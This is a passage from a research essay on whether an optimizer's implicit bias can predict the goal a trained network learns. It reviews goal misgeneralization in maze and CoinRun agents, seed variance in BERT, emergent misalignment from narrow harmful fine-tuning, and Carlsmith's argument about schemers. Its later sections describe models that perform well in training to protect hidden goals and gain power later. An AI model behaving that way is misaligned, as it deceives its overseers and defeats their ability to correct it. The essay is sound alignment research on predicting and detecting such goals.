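The single-pass result doesn't mean that the choice of optimizer is irrelevant in pretraining either. Vyas and colleagues varied the batch size, not the update rule, and models pretrained with Muon and AdamW can behave differently after fine-tuning. A constant supply of new text removes most of the gap between training and test loss, but it doesn't determine how a model responds to kinds of input that the text rarely or never contains.

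### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning often uses a small dataset several times, and reinforcement learning may reuse a limited set of problems. In both cases a model may come much closer to an exact fit than in pretraining, which makes the theory more relevant. But both start from pretrained weights instead of small random ones, and the starting point can determine which exact fit an optimizer reaches.

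Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how much the search method matters when the search starts from pretrained weights. Their method, RandOpt, adds random noise to those weights thousands of times, scores each altered model on a task and keeps the best ones, usually 50. These models answer new questions by majority vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat the reinforcement-learning methods PPO and GRPO at equal training compute.

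The vote accounts for much of this success. On the number puzzle Countdown, RandOpt reached 70% with 2,000 guesses and a 7-billion-parameter model, while the standard methods reached about 79% when they also used a vote over 50 answers. Some of the improvement was also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems the original model had gotten wrong.

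A follow-up, *Iterative RandOpt*, repeatedly trains a single model to imitate the best random ones. Without a final vote, it reached 92.9% on the same kind of problems, more than PPO or GRPO with the same compute.

Random guessing failed without pretraining and barely helped the smallest pretrained models. Pretraining therefore seems to produce weights with many useful solutions nearby, which several search methods can find. This resembles the volume hypothesis, although these solutions only improve performance on a task and need not fit its data exactly.

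But the nearby solutions differ. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes to the weights on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The changes that helped most on one task often hurt others, and this specialization increased with model size. Two models with equal scores on the fine-tuning task can therefore behave quite differently on other tasks, even when good solutions are so common that random guessing finds them.

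## Whether optimizer bias can forecast a network's learned objective

If two networks with the same training score can pursue different goals, an optimizer's bias might help predict which goal training will produce. Such a forecast depends on five premises:

1. The training data allow several exact fits with different objectives.
2. The optimizer's choice among them follows a rule that we can state.
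3. We can work out what the rule implies for a real network without simply training it.
4. The rule determines how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.
5. An objective describes that behavior well.

If the first premise is false, the data determine the objective and the optimizer's bias doesn't matter. If any other premise is false, knowing the bias isn't enough to forecast an objective.

### Two goals that coincide in training

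Suppose an agent picks one of two fruits and gets a reward of 1 for the ripe one and 0 for the other. Its sensors measure each fruit's redness and softness. In training, the ripe fruit always reads 2 higher in redness and 1 higher in softness, so "pick the redder fruit" and "pick the softer fruit" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different choices only on new inputs, such as a ripe green fruit next to an unripe red one, where the ripe fruit reads 2 lower in redness and 1 higher in softness.

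The agent gives each fruit a score of w₁·redness + w₂·softness, and the difference between the scores determines how likely it is to pick each one. With a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded choices more likely, every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1). Gradient descent starting from zero weights therefore produces the direction (2, 1), which has the largest Euclidean margin. Sign descent produces the direction (1, 1), which has the largest ℓ∞ margin.

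These margin results imply that both agents prefer the unripe red fruit to the ripe green one. If the red fruit is paler and the green one softer, so that the difference is (−1, 1.5), gradient descent's agent still picks the red fruit, but sign descent's agent picks the ripe green one.

However, the forecast depends on the sensors' units. If the softness readings were three times as large, the training difference would be (2, 3), and both optimizers would produce agents that prefer the ripe green fruit to the unripe red one. In a deep network, the hidden layers set these scales, and training changes them.

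Low rank is evidence that one goal covers all of an agent's tasks, but it doesn't identify the goal. Suppose the agent also sorts and packs fruit, with a separate pair of weights for each task. If the resulting 3 × 2 matrix has rank one, the agent trades redness against softness in the same way in all three tasks. But the matrix has rank one whether every row is (1, 0) or every row is (0, 1).

Sharpness doesn't distinguish the goals in this agent. The curvature of the training objective depends only on the training score, 2w₁ + w₂, so the weights (3, 0), which use only redness, are exactly as sharp as (0, 6), which use only softness.

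It does distinguish them if each weight is the square of a parameter and we train the score toward 6 with the squared loss. As in the earlier diagonal networks, label noise then pushes the agent toward the flatter solution, which uses softness, while gradient flow from a tiny initialization leads it to use redness.

### Agents with the same reward and different goals

Real agents can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player crosses an obstacle course to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the course. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ran to the end without trying to pick it up. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

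Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another color. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem, mostly with no loss of skill at getting through the maze.

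Better training can remove some of this ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it minimizes the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the agent earns there. If ripe green fruits were rare, an agent that ignored them would lose little average reward but have a large worst-case regret.

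In the paper's experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. These methods also can't separate goals that coincide in every available training environment, so the optimizer's bias could still affect which of those goals the network learns.

### Path dependence and random seeds

For linear classifiers, the margin theorems give a rule for which solution the optimizer reaches. But Razin and Cohen found a matrix factorization problem where no norm can describe the solution reached. A rule for deep networks may have to account for the course of training.

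Path dependence is how much the final network depends on details of training, such as the random seed, the order of the data or small changes in the setup. If it is high, what a network learns early tends to persist. A check halfway through training is informative, and early interventions can have lasting effects, but two laboratories with slightly different procedures may produce networks with different objectives. If path dependence is low, most runs end at similar solutions, and we can predict the result by comparing the possible solutions directly, for example by their simplicity. A check halfway through is less reliable, because later training may replace what the network has learned by then.

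What the fruit agent learns can depend on its starting weights, even though it follows a simple rule. Suppose one agent starts gradient descent at (−1, 2) and another at (0, 0). Both starting points give the two training fruits equal scores, so both agents begin by guessing. Updates totaling (2, 1) bring their weights to (1, 3) and (2, 1), respectively, and both agents then pick the ripe fruit in 99.3% of training cases. When choosing between the ripe green fruit and the unripe red one, the first agent picks the ripe fruit 73% of the time and the second only 5% of the time.

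This difference disappears if training with very small steps continues about five times as long, because the first agent also begins to prefer the red fruit. Its success in training rises only to 99.9% over that time, so the reward would have barely reflected the change. An early check of its preference would have led to the wrong prediction.

Seeds can matter just as much in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on ordinary test data ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

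*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that these runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the randomness of the training batches. It also reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that used sentence structure and those that mostly compared words lie in separate basins of the loss. The runs therefore seem to have split into distinct groups. Sharpness may not help tell such groups apart, since it failed to predict which of 50 other BERT models would do badly on shifted data.

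Some variation between seeds is only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this noise from real differences between trained networks by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error was 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on the underlying distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. The 66-point range in McCoy and colleagues' experiment is far too wide to be mostly noise.

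Rare outcomes are harder to forecast. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trains one large model can't tell from that run whether the model's goal is typical.

A rule may determine the learned objective even if results vary across random seeds, because the rule may depend on the starting weights. But if we don't know how those weights affect the result, we can forecast only probabilities.

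### Estimating a bias from a trained network

Even a correct rule may be hard to apply. The central flow tracks small networks closely, but simulating it takes more computation than training them. A method published in May 2026 instead estimates the bias from already trained networks.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, assume that the final weights minimize the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty must cancel. The method has three steps:

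1. Choose a family of penalties, such as λ‖θ‖² with unknown strength λ.
2. Compute the gradients of the loss and the penalty at the final weights θ.
3. Find the strength at which the two gradients come closest to canceling.

Ridge regression on the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is a simple check of the method. With λ = 1, the solution is (5/6)·(1, 2), and the model's error there is −5/6. The gradient of the loss is −(5/6)·(1, 2), and the gradient of the penalty ½λ‖w‖² is λ·(5/6)·(1, 2). The two gradients cancel only when λ = 1, so the method recovers the correct λ.

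But the gradient of the squared loss is zero at an exact fit, so the estimated strength is also zero, whether gradient descent reached (1, 2) or sign descent reached (5/3, 5/3). A second version from Rudoler and colleagues avoids this problem by using the whole path of training. It fits a penalty to the differences between the actual updates and the steps that the loss alone would produce.

They tested the method in four settings:

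| Source of regularization | Result |
|---|---|
| Known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties in deep ReLU networks | Accurate for medium penalties, poor for very large or very small ones |
| Early stopping in linear regression | Recovered the penalty matrix that theory predicts, using ten runs on different datasets |
| Finite steps in gradient descent | Used the path version to recover the known penalty on steep slopes |
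| Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training | A ridge penalty explained little of the remaining loss gradient |

The early-stopping test also included a simpler, diagonal penalty fitted to a single run. This penalty didn't match the theoretical matrix, but training with it reproduced the original weights. A penalty can therefore reproduce one solution without being the true rule, so it might fail on other data.

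As a more demanding check in the dropout experiment, Rudoler and colleagues retrained ten digit classifiers from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the estimated ridge penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither. The retrained networks classified a median of 1.655% of test images differently from the originals, although every network classified all its training images correctly.

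None of these tests compares update rules such as Adam's and Muon's. The method needs at least part of a training run, so it can measure a bias but can't forecast one from the update rule alone. It could still help with forecasting if a bias measured in small or early runs also held in larger or later ones.

### Forecasting the preferences of maze agents

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) came closer to forecasting a goal. The agents learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape, and some then learned to reach a second object. Brown and Young wanted to predict which of two objects an agent would choose in mazes unlike those it had trained on.

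Brown and Young's model replaces a network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables, one for each color and shape. An object's value is its color's value plus its shape's value. Training on a goal raises these values until the goal's total reaches a fixed level, and features that the network learns more easily receive more of the increase. A second stage of training starts from the values at the end of the first. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the choices of 298 trained agents.

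The published numbers imply specific forecasts. After training on red crosses, for example, the model gives a cross a much higher value than the color red. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, it predicts that the agent will reach the cross first about 58% of the time, the ring first about 9%, and neither about 33%.

Across all agents and objects, the predicted values had a rank correlation of 0.79 with values estimated from the agents' choices. In a harder test, a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage persisted, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. But a version of the model that ignored the order predicted preferences almost as well, so path dependence accounted for a fairly small share of the differences.

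This is good evidence that we can forecast some learned preferences without training each new agent, but the forecast isn't based on optimizer bias. The 57 numbers come from agents that all used the same training algorithm and architecture, and nothing in the model represents the update rule. Each agent also had only one seed, so the experiment didn't measure how much preferences vary between identical setups.

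### From weights to unfamiliar inputs

In a linear model, a rule that determines the direction of the weights also determines every choice the model makes on new inputs. A deep network applies its weights to features it learns, which may not match the features people have in mind.

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, many agents had apparently learned to detect a yellow line through only the red or the green color channel, which together encode yellow in an image. Agents that seemed to choose by shape, taking a green line over a yellow gem, may therefore have been responding to color. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. A forecaster who considered only "yellow" and "line" as possible goals would have missed this reliance on a single channel.

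The best evidence that general properties of a solution can predict broad behavior comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this result in a preregistered survey. The paper compares a solution to the fine-tuning task that makes the model harmful only in the narrow domain with one that makes it harmful in general. The general solution was more efficient and more stable.

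An earlier post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains these terms. The general solution had a lower training loss, even after accounting for the size of the change to the weights, and its performance dropped less when the researchers perturbed it. These properties resemble a large margin and low sharpness. To get the narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's behavior elsewhere. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model returned to the general solution.

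This links the optimizer's bias to something close to a learned objective, but only after researchers had found both solutions and could compare them. The post doesn't explain why pretraining gives a model a general notion of evil that is so easy to reinforce. Without an explanation, we can't know in advance which broad solutions will be efficient in a new case.

Changing the optimizer's settings may not change the result. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one type of training data. None achieved better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is evidence against a strong effect of the schedule in this case, but the test may not have covered differences between update rules.

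The phenomenon also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more likely to show it. It usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early could avoid it. A forecast would therefore need to specify the model and the stopping point as well as the optimizer.

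### When an objective describes behavior

Any behavior fits some objective if we allow the objective to be as complicated as the behavior. Even an agent that acts at random maximizes the objective of doing exactly what it did. Describing a network by an objective is useful only if the description is simple and predicts choices we haven't seen.

Brown and Young's agents passed such a test. The researchers used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and ran each agent through 100 mazes per pair. They gave each object a single score based on three-quarters of the pairs, then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Training did not require the agents to have such consistent preferences.

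However, these are preferences between visible objects, whereas an objective such as gaining power would involve long plans in many kinds of situations. A language model could also pursue one goal when writing code and another when chatting, in which case a single objective would describe it poorly. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes reconstructing the principles a model follows from its behavior, its explanations and its internal activity. Some measurement of this kind would be needed to check forecasts about language models.

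### Arguments about which objectives to expect

One pessimistic argument starts from the fact that gradient descent follows the steepest path rather than the shortest. Early in training, a network may not yet represent what the reward depends on, so training reinforces crude rules based on things that correlate with it. Once these rules earn most of the reward, there is little gradient left to replace them. If the network later learns to plan, training will direct that ability toward the goals those rules imply. A capable enough network could then work out what training rewards and behave well to protect its own goals.

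The maze experiments support an early step of this argument. When the two stages' goals shared a feature, Brown and Young's agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The later steps concern planning and deception. These agents weren't capable of either, and the theorems about margin, rank and sharpness don't address them.

Carlsmith examines similar arguments in the report *Scheming AIs* about schemers, which are models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith notes that if SGD can always find the kind of model it favors, enough training will produce it regardless of what the model learned first. Schemers might have an advantage because their goals can be simpler, and a disadvantage because they have to do extra reasoning.

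Carlsmith considers two ways a schemer could arise if the training path does matter. In the first, a model happens to acquire an ambitious long-term goal that correlates with reward, then realizes that performing well in training serves this goal. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks the assumption that the model would acquire a long-term goal is one of the weaker parts of the story. Developers might also train such goals away before the model understands its situation, though they may not think to test for every goal.

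In the other case, the model understands its situation but has a goal that doesn't earn the maximum reward, and SGD makes the easiest change that fixes this. Many different long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to the model's current goal. But the intended goal may be close too. If a model is meant to collect gold coins but has learned to collect round gold things, correcting the concept could be as easy as making the goal long-term. SGD also moves in small steps, and each step toward scheming would have to increase the reward.

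"Easiest" here means whatever change SGD would make. To turn this argument into a forecast, we would need an independent way to measure how far apart two goals are. Distance between weights is an unreliable measure, because rescaling a ReLU network can move its weights far from their original values without changing its behavior.

Quintin Pope, who reviewed 16 papers on the biases of SGD, is more optimistic about the research. He focuses on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one input changes the outputs on others. Researchers can use the kernel to rank functions by how easily a network learns them. They can readily relate this ranking to how rapidly the functions vary, but not to traits such as deception or power-seeking. Pope considers relating the ranking to such traits the main bottleneck. He suggests studying the kernels of pretrained language models,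 which may already make meaningful behaviors easier to learn.

Pope expects that if the translation succeeded, even rough estimates at several points in training could indicate whether a model was inclined toward such behaviors. This method would suit a path-dependent process because it wouldn't require one formula for the final result. But it would require measurements during training, so it would be closer to monitoring than to forecasting.

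Another approach is to consider which motivations would cause a model to behave in ways that training reinforces. A model that seeks reward, a schemer, and a model with a patchwork of narrow habits could all earn the maximum reward, so reward alone can't distinguish them, just as training error can't distinguish solutions that fit the data exactly. On this view, the optimizer's implicit bias would be one of several influences on which model is most likely, along with what the model learned in pretraining and how developers test and revise it. Even a complete theory of the optimizer would therefore provide only part of a forecast.

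### A test with predictions made in advance

To test whether an optimizer's bias can forecast a goal, researchers need to vary the optimizer and measure the resulting goals. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW for training agents and found that Muon with a high learning rate led to more success late in training. It measured success at the task, and agents with different goals can be equally successful. Brown and Young measured preferences but kept the training algorithm fixed.

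A fair test could combine the two in a simple maze environment. Before any training, the forecaster would publish the network, the training mazes, the distribution of starting weights, the stopping rule and every setting of the optimizers, such as SGD, AdamW and Muon. The forecaster would also predict what share of agents will prefer each candidate goal under each optimizer, on a fixed set of mazes where the goals conflict. The forecast should include a probability for "none of these", since the agents might learn to pursue something unlisted, such as a color channel.

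Researchers would start the three optimizers from the same sets of weights and compare the agents at equal training reward. They would measure skill separately, because an agent that gets lost hasn't necessarily learned a different goal. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, a competent agent stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time on its way to the first, so choosing one object 80% of the time counted as a full preference for it.

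The experiment would need many seeds. If half the agents trained with one optimizer prefer color and 70% of those trained with another do, about 93 agents per optimizer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One run in the simplified maze took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so 100 agents for each of three optimizers would take about 200 hours in total.

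The forecaster could derive the prediction from theory alone or, in an easier version, first study agents trained with AdamW and then predict the results for SGD and Muon. Either forecast should be compared with a baseline that gives the same probabilities for every optimizer. If the baseline did equally well, knowing the optimizer's bias would have added nothing, even if both were accurate.
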